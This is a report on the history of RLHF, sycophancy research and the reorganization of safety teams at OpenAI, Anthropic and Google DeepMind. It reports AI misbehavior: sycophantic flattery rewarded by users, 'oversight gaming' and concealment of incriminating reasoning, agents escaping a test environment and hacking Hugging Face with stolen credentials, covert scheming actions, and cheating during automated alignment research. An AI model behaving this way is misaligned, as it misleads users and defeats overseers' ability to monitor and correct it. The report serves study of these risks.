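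Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement with the user by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy when the raters value correction.

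The researchers also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since people who hold a mistaken belief may reward a model for sharing it. If they are right, replacing contractors' judgments with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would encourage sycophancy even if users were as careful as contractors.

Other experiments suggest that people do like sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. When participants discussed conflicts from their own lives,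 the sycophantic model left them more convinced that they were right, less willing to make amends and more eager to keep using it. In an earlier version of the study (2025), participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more.

These experiments are good evidence that user approval can reward a model for giving harmful advice. They measured what people believed and intended after using a model, so they are weaker evidence of lasting harm. Most of the evidence on severe harm comes from individual cases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on AI sycophancy responded to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people who had begun "spiraling" after conversations with chatbots. Such cases don't show how common severe harm is or how much of it results from how companies train their models.

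### Did the product cause the problem or expose it?

One interpretation of the GPT-4o episode is that product incentives pushed an alignment method toward training models to win users' approval. The strongest evidence is that OpenAI gave more weight to favorable user reactions than to its own experts' doubts when it decided to launch. The company also chose to add a reward based on users' approval, and research on emotional reliance had not reached the people deciding whether to launch.

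But incentives at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, because the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested had a similar bias. InstructGPT also treated false premises as true before OpenAI had a mass-market chatbot. Human judgments were a flawed reward from the beginning, and the chatbot made the flaw worse by adding less careful judgments.

The other interpretation is that deployment exposed a failure that RLHF's inventors had predicted, which made it possible to study. The failure fits their warnings about training on approval. Millions of users revealed within days what the launch tests had missed, and OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation. The company has since made some of the neglected research part of its routine testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of emotional reliance for users under 18, on which the new model did better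 than its predecessor.

Still, researchers had been publishing measurements of sycophancy since 2022, and OpenAI's own rules discouraged it before the April release. The release exposed a weakness in how the company decided what to ship, which is less valuable than discovering sycophancy would have been. It also revealed little about the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve, because the experts noticed something and the company overruled them.

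OpenAI did have a commercial reason to withdraw the update, since obvious flattery made people trust ChatGPT less. But the findings by Cheng and colleagues suggest that commercial pressure has limits. If people prefer a moderately sycophantic model and trust it more, that pressure will correct only the sycophancy they notice and dislike.

### RLHF in late 2026

Leading developers still train on human preferences. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the material used in Claude Opus 5's reinforcement learning. It also says Anthropic may train on chats that users report through thumbs buttons, though this doesn't necessarily mean the thumbs themselves are used as a reward. According to the model's system card, Anthropic still pays workers to choose between answers.

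OpenAI has disclosed less about this part of its training. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, examples generated by earlier models, and data that experienced professionals created to represent real office work. The summary doesn't mention preference comparisons or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much OpenAI still relies on either.

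Preference training now has a smaller share of researchers' attention. Lambert said in March 2026 that work on human preferences continued but was "evolving far more slowly" and away from the industry's main focus. Developers were using more computing power at every stage of training and shifting more of it to checkable rewards, and the newest work trained models to act as agents over many steps. The amount of preference data had not necessarily fallen. By Lambert's rough figures, InstructGPT used about 100,000 preference examples and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, about a million. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes today's wider set of post-training techniques as having grown around RLHF's core methods.

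More capable models have also made one form of overoptimization more pressing. In 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could. In 2026, OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how it would be graded or monitored. It flagged some cases as "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on such thoughts in a way that makes a test result misleading. This evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports in the Astra system card that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

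## Does alignment research fare better inside model training or in a team of its own?

After dissolving Superalignment in May 2024, OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). It has since moved other safety and alignment groups closer to the people who train and release its models. These changes are a rough test of whether safety researchers should work alongside the people building AI or apart from them.

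### Access or independence

A researcher inside model training can study a model before its release and test a change on a real training run. If the change works, the people who need to adopt it are close colleagues. InstructGPT reached customers this way. Such a researcher can also object to a plan while it is still easy to alter. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not reached the people who approved the launch.

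A separate team has more time for research because a launch is less likely to pull its members away. It can pursue questions with no product use, and its leaders can argue for computing power directly with the company's executives. It is also in a better position to object to a release, because it is awkward to judge whether a model is safe enough when your own manager has promised to release it. Banks often keep risk officers out of the traders' chain of command for the same reason.

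Both arrangements can fail. A separate team may produce results that nobody uses, and a company can cut the team without delaying a product. Researchers inside model training may keep postponing their work on future models.

The best arrangement probably depends on the job. People who invent training methods need constant access to model training, while independence matters more for people who judge finished models. Long-term research needs both access to training and years of protected time. People who argue about "the safety team" often mix up these jobs, and OpenAI's reorganizations affected all of them.

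| Date | Group | Its job | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Aligning AI far more capable than people | Dissolved it and spread its work across the company |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Dissolved it and moved its staff to other teams |
| August 2025 | Model Behavior | Shaping how models interact with people | Moved it into Post Training |
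| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | Dissolved it and moved its seven staff to other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety teams | Testing models and building safeguards | Put them under a vice president of research and safety |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Divided the work by subject, but denies dissolving the team |

### One person in charge of both

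When Leike left, WIRED reported that Schulman, who already co-led post-training, would lead OpenAI's research on the risks of more powerful models. One person was now responsible for both alignment research and the training that made ChatGPT useful, so the two were about as integrated as they could be. Schulman also knew the subject well, having co-written OpenAI's main study of overoptimization.

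OpenAI named him head of alignment science and gave him a seat on its new Safety and Security Committee, which was to advise the board on safety. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) listed the other members as Altman, three more directors, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Most of the committee therefore worked for the company whose safety decisions it reviewed. In September 2024 OpenAI turned the committee into an independent body of the board, without Altman and chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the power to delay a release. This gave the committee some independence from management, although its members still depended on OpenAI's staff for much of what they knew about a model.

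Schulman left for Anthropic that August, less than three months after taking on the alignment work. He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it.

His departure is some evidence against combining the two jobs. He decided that he could concentrate on alignment better elsewhere, which suggests that running post-training left him too little time for it. But he also wanted to do less managing, and he stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. He held both jobs too briefly for his case to show much about whether the research itself would have suffered.

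### What the mission alignment team was for

In September 2024, Altman put Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI safety researcher, in charge of a new mission alignment team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By February 2026 the company had disbanded the team and made Achiam its "chief futurist."

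Other accounts make the mission alignment team sound more technical. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, cited OpenAI's description of the team's work as keeping its systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Gizmodo called the team the apparent successor to Superalignment. Platformer's description is more plausible because OpenAI had distributed Superalignment's research four months before it created the new team, and seven people could hardly have taken over the work of about 25.

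The end of the mission alignment team is therefore weak evidence of how technical alignment research was faring. It matters more for who could object inside OpenAI, because the team's members were supposed to represent the company's mission there. The team lasted about 16 months, and Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026.

AGI Readiness had a similar advisory role. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying that he wanted to publish more freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who had counted the departures from AGI safety work, had made a stronger complaint that August. He told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Having its own name and manager does not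 make a team independent, because the company can still control what it publishes.

The Model Behavior team better illustrates how integration can help. According to TechCrunch, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in an August 2025 memo that the team's roughly 14 researchers would join Post Training and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer. OpenAI confirmed the change. Months earlier, changes in training had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The same training shapes a model's manner and its usefulness, so researchers who study one have good reason to be on the same team as those who work on the other. But the Model Behavior team was already working on a current product, so the move doesn't show that long-term research would benefit too.

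### Safety and research under one executive

OpenAI's largest reorganization came in July 2026. Zeff reported in WIRED that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a change meant to integrate safety and research. Heidecke had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and run safety systems since 2024. Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

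In a memo to staff explaining the change, Chen wrote that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. He told WIRED that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions."

Chen's argument is reasonable. A separate team that receives a model shortly before launch can find faults but has little time to fix them, and shorter release cycles leave even less. The safety teams' new head, Glaese, was also an alignment researcher rather than an executive who sells products. Before joining OpenAI, she was the first author of DeepMind's study of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

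But the merger also weakens a check. Separate heads of research and safety have to take a disagreement to someone above them both, while one executive who runs both can settle it without anyone higher up hearing of it. Whether this happens at OpenAI depends on how Glaese and her superiors handle objections, which an organization chart doesn't show.

Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the merger came just after the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that this model showed some worrying forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones. But Gizmodo pointed out that no direct evidence showed OpenAI had cut back safety procedures to release products faster. Its more generous explanation was that the industry is immature and the points in development that need safety work keep moving.

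Heidecke was one of several people to leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and later led AI safety teams, left in July, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and many executives outside safety left that summer too. One of Axios' sources called the wider departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders, so they aren't all evidence of a dispute about safety.

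Repeated reorganization may do more harm than any one structure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Axios also cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization when those models escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. In just over two years after Superalignment ended, responsibility for alignment passed from Leike and Sutskever to Schulman and later to Glaese. Such changes make it hard to sustain a long research program like Superalignment's four-year plan.

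### Did OpenAI disband the preparedness team?

The preparedness team had a different job from alignment researchers. It assessed whether OpenAI's models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the risk. A team like this has the strongest case for independence, because its findings can be a reason to hold back a model.

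In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before its share sale. Constantin was mainly concerned that no single team could now see all the risks together.

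An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim the next day, telling Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom OpenAI now called its head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

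Both sides describe separate people leading work on separate risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's answer partly addresses Constantin's concern, because one executive, Jain, receives all the findings. But Jain also manages other safety work, and the spokesperson's statement did not mention the head of preparedness OpenAI had hired earlier in the year.

Dividing the work makes sense because testing a model's knowledge of viruses takes different skills from testing whether it can break into a computer, and because specialists who work with the people building safeguards can help fix problems as well as report them. But a model might seem safe when tested separately for hacking and for acting on its own, and still be dangerous when it does both. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials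 to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone has to look for such combinations of risks, whether or not OpenAI calls the group a team.

### A resignation and three dismissals

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had recently resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its rules for measuring and managing severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters story, summarized his argument that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that advanced AI needed safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

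Robinson objected mainly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, quoted him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error." He argued that this approach's failures become more serious as models become more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hardworking, so his complaint was about the conditions they worked in.

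An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A statement by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted by thezvi, supports this. He wrote after the training pause that summer that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while smaller runs tested its safeguards. This supports the case for integration, since executives who controlled training used that control to slow it down. But the decision came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it doesn't address Robinson's objection to learning from failures after they happen.

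Robinson and Chen both said that launches were following one another very quickly. Chen concluded that safety staff should work more closely with the people preparing each model, whereas Robinson thought the company should slow down until it understood its systems better. Integration can help researchers keep up with a fast schedule, but it doesn't slow the schedule unless one of them has the authority to stop a launch.

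Days after the essay appeared, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, announced that OpenAI had fired them the previous week. They posted a letter they had sent to the company's leadership and safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported both sides. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers said they feared that how the company handled the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

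OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted the company as saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information." OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was.

Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job, and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

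Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule in a way that frightens other staff. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff outside its safety teams. Without that information, they can't conclude that OpenAI punished dissent. The dismissals do show that safety staff can be vulnerable when their work involves talking to people outside the company, because their employer decides afterward whether they were too open.

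### The research that came out of these teams

OpenAI kept producing alignment research throughout. The most important work for this comparison is a training method used in its products, a study of deceptive models, and a study of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning.

Deliberative alignment, a training method that Guan and colleagues described in December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trains it to think about them before answering. In ordinary RLHF, a model has to infer what people want from many separate judgments.

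The researchers first gave a model the relevant rules along with a request and had it reason its way to an answer. A second model, which could also read the rules, filtered out poor answers. They then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so it had to learn what the rules were and when to use them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with the second model scoring answers against the rules. They hid the first model's reasoning from the second model during this stage to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning that would earn a better score.

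Deliberative alignment clearly changed shipped models. OpenAI used it for its o-series of reasoning models, beginning with o1, and reported that it made them better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers while refusing fewer harmless requests. Glaese, Heidecke and Jain co-wrote the paper on it. The method fits the case for integration well because safety researchers with access to training developed something useful and the company adopted it quickly.

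The method's value for long-horizon problems is less certain. It needs fewer human-written examples, and a written rule is easier to inspect than a pattern in thousands of ratings. But the scoring model still has to recognize when an answer breaks a rule, so the method doesn't solve the problem that scalable oversight is meant to address.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI for deceptive behavior, applied the method to a problem closer to the one Superalignment had studied. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen and colleagues, describes their attempt to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The researchers measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting important information, and trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on rules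 that forbade them.

On 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some serious failures remained. The trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models suspecting a test, in which case the results would overstate how safely they act outside tests.

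This work directly addresses a long-horizon problem. Its effect on products is less clear, because the experiment used research versions of the models. OpenAI said at the time that it had taken steps to make GPT-5 less likely to deceive or cheat, but those steps may not have included the experimental training. The study is evidence against a strict choice between integration and separation. It used a method from product training and needed models that only OpenAI could provide, but much of the testing expertise came from Apollo, which had no product to launch. Balesni, one of the Apollo researchers on the study, later joined OpenAI.

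The third study concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. This works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as pretraining improves. Better base models may therefore be harder to monitor, even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

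That is a problem now, and also a long-term one because monitoring matters most for models whose work people can't easily check. There is no sign yet that the study has changed a released model, but its findings could help OpenAI decide how to build the next one or whether to release it.

OpenAI's safety news is more about products. Its *Safety* page listed nine items from October 7 to November 9, 2026, including protections for teenagers, a model for cybersecurity work, action against deceptive influence operations and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Only one title mentioned misalignment. Companies write their news for customers and the public, so the list is a poor measure of what OpenAI's researchers do, but it shows which safety work is easiest for the company to advertise.

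How OpenAI organizes its teams matters most for research on monitoring. Researchers need access to pretraining to discover that a better base model is harder to oversee, which favors integrating them into model training. They also need enough standing to act on that discovery, which may mean giving up some of the improvement or delaying a release. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in September why it had released GPT-6 Astra after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring. OpenAI had measured and disclosed the problem, as integrated safety researchers should be able to do, but still released the model.

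## Did Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow the same path?

OpenAI's alignment team lost its leaders around the time of a fight over who should run the company, so its history alone isn't enough to tell how a technique's commercial success usually affects long-term research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best available comparisons. Both employed some of RLHF's inventors and trained chat assistants with the method before ChatGPT came out.

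### The researchers who founded Anthropic

Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Amodei and another founder, Tom Brown, had co-written the 2017 RLHF paper. But most of the people who would build InstructGPT, including Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe, stayed at OpenAI. Christiano left separately. Anthropic's founders were better known for GPT-3 and for studying how models improve with scale.

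Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that the founders left OpenAI to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI safety. Dario described the bet as "scaling plus safety" and said they had been making it inside a larger organization that was not built around it. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said the group expected more computing power to keep improving models, but not to give those models the right values.

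The split was also personal, following years of disputes over power and credit, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. When Altman asked Amodei to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public good" companies, which study AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Business Today (2026) reported that he still attributed his departure to a lack of shared vision and trust.

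RLHF's commercial success can't have caused these departures, because OpenAI first offered customers an instruction-following model in January 2021, after Amodei had resigned. The memo suggests that he already considered OpenAI too commercial when it was selling only a base model.

### Anthropic's assistants

Anthropic applied RLHF to a general chat assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from a 52-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers talked to it and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.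 They also updated the model roughly weekly for about five weeks and had crowdworkers judge the new versions.

Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, whereas OpenAI had given its labelers detailed instructions. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, against 77% in OpenAI's summarization work. The crowdworkers knew they should reward honesty, but they often preferred replies with broken web addresses.

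Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, but one trained on both could learn to reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones. RLHF lowered small models' scores on academic tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training. The two companies used mostly different tests, so these results don't directly conflict with OpenAI's earlier finding of an alignment tax in a larger model.

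Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the assistant refused many controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. To fix this, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harm with about ten written principles and trained the model in two stages.

1. The researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbor's wifi. They had it criticize its answer using one of the principles and rewrite it, then repeated this with other principles. They fine-tuned a model on the final answers.
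2. They generated pairs of answers from this new model and had an AI model pick the one that better fitted a principle. They mixed these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the constitutional model to assistants trained on human labels for harm. It was less harmful at the same level of helpfulness, and it explained its refusals. InstructGPT had offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Amodei told Fortune that the constitutional model recognized the question as a joke.

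Anthropic's researchers wanted AI to help supervise systems that might exceed human ability. They also wanted to change a model's goals without collecting new labels each time, which would help any company that updates its product often. Constitutional AI was a modest step toward scalable oversight that also made training more convenient. Crowdworkers could still judge the answers, so it did not test the hardest case, in which people cannot. The researchers also warned that automating supervision might make a model's training harder for people to understand.

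### Claude before ChatGPT

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo says training ended in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Amodei later said he had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

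The race began despite the delay, which Perrigo thought had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him he suspected delaying was the right decision, but that "it's not totally clear-cut."

The delay is good evidence that a company can hold back a finished product for safety reasons. But Anthropic then had only about 50 employees and no popular product to protect. It also ended the delay partly because of its competitors, saying it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. Its decision in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how it would act with large revenues at stake.

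### Product training and alignment research at Anthropic

In the same 2023 statement, Anthropic divided its safety work into two kinds. "Alignment capabilities" meant developing training methods such as RLHF, constitutional AI and debate. "Alignment science" meant finding out whether those methods worked and whether they would still work on more capable models. Anthropic defended RLHF as safety research, partly because its work on constitutional AI and debate had depended on it. It also argued that developers might invest more in safety if alignment made their models more valuable. Leike, at OpenAI, made much the same argument about RLHF a few months later.

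The company's job advertisements suggest a similar division of labor. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* describes a Post-Training team that turns base models into the Claude models people use, and Index Ventures (2026) still listed the job in July 2026. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* describes another team that develops training for honesty, moral reasoning and good character. Anthropic also lists an Alignment team, separate from its Interpretability team, that studies the risks of AI models and how to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Job advertisements describe the work a company wants done, so they are weak evidence of how researchers divide their time.

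Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists about 35 research items from 2025 and 19 from the first seven months of 2026, though some are short notes or data releases rather than full studies. Many address problems that worried RLHF's inventors, such as models with hidden goals, models that sabotage their work, and deception that a monitor misses. The team's auditing methods are also useful before a model is released, so Anthropic's long-term research is connected to its products.

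Some of this work continues Superalignment's plan to automate alignment research. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude look for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure in other models. It measured success like this:

share of safety gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

If a fix raises a model's score from 60% to 90%, it has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Claude's methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, they closed an average of 85%, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%, though the researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

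Anthropic then tried the approach on a model meant for customers. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test required a partly trained product model, which outsiders could not have obtained.

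The experiment was less relevant to faults that nobody can detect, because Anthropic scored the methods on benchmarks and simulated conversations, and a fix could score well on these and still miss a failure that they didn't measure. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the AI researchers' work. If the method holds up, it will help with both aims, because the best fix used about 15,000 times less data than Anthropic's normal alignment training.

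### Sparrow, and what came after it

DeepMind was involved in RLHF from the beginning. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked there. In September 2022 DeepMind researchers described Sparrow, a chatbot for answering factual questions. Geoffrey Irving, by then at DeepMind, was last author on the Sparrow paper.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot based on a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats or giving financial advice. Raters compared Sparrow's answers, as in ordinary RLHF. In separate conversations, they tried to make it break a particular rule, then reported whether it had. The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of judgment and combined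 the scores for reinforcement learning.

Asking about specific rules made the judgments more reliable. Raters' agreement was 0.53 when they considered specific rules and 0.37 when they considered harm in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model that checked specific rules also detected violations better than one trained to recognize harm of any kind.

Sparrow could search Google and show raters the passage it had relied on. When it gave evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. For some rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice, it did no better than its starting model. One likely reason is that a search often found convincing web pages to support a bad answer.

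Training also made Sparrow more biased toward stereotypes on test questions that did not contain enough information to answer, where the right response was "I don't know." Its average bias score on these questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means always favoring the stereotype. People rating one conversation at a time would find this hard to catch, because each answer could obey the rules while the answers as a whole became more biased.

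Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules needed substantial work before real-world use, and Google never released Sparrow as a product. In April 2023 the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined organization built the Gemini models. Gemini's developers also used human feedback, but the method was so widespread by then that this doesn't show how much they took from Sparrow. Two of Sparrow's four lead authors, Amelia (Mia) Glaese and Nat McAleese, later worked at OpenAI.

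DeepMind's long-term safety researchers kept their own team. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* describes the AGI Safety and Alignment Team as a successor to the company's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams, with Legg as executive sponsor. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called it the company's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk. Shah and Farquhar (2026) described it in almost the same words in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

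But the team has changed how it works with Gemini's developers. In the past it avoided Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. Now a group called Deep Alignment chooses projects that seem likely to help with future systems, then works with Gemini teams to put the results into production. Shah and Farquhar think current models are probably similar to those that will substantially speed up AI research, and that early choices may affect how later models turn out. They also want to be prepared in case Gemini models soon drive AI research themselves.

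The diversion argument predicts that a long-horizon team will move closer to a product, as this one did. The team's reasons concern how soon dangerous AI might arrive, not revenue, though researchers at a company with a valuable product may find such reasons easier to accept. The team also had a scientific reason to change its interpretability work. It had been studying sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into simpler patterns, but got mostly negative results when it tried them on practical tasks. It then helped build probes, which detect misuse of Gemini from the model's internal activity.

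The team still works on problems with no obvious product use. One is a weakness in debate that lets a dishonest debater split an easy question into many hard ones, so that the opponent can't tell which contains the mistake. In the team's new version, the opponent assigns probabilities to the claims instead of picking one to attack, and the dishonest debater has to say which probability is wrong. The group working on scalable oversight also spends most of its effort on debate, although Shah and Farquhar say that its recent experiments are unpublished.

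### Comparing the three companies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles post-training | Post Training team | Post-Training team, with separate work on alignment fine-tuning | Gemini teams |
| What happened to the long-horizon team | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024 and spread its work across the company | Anthropic has kept a separate alignment team | DeepMind has kept a separate team, which now works more closely with Gemini teams |
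| Examples of research from 2025 and 2026 | Reducing covert actions; how training affects the monitoring of reasoning | Auditing models for hidden goals; automating alignment research | Monitoring reasoning; debate; controlling AI agents that may be misaligned |

The three companies are a small sample, and they are not independent. Leike, a leading alignment researcher, worked at all three, and he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the end of OpenAI's team helped strengthen Anthropic's. Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Glaese and McAleese went from DeepMind to OpenAI. The companies also compete for the same customers and staff, and they sometimes work together. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for alignment problems.

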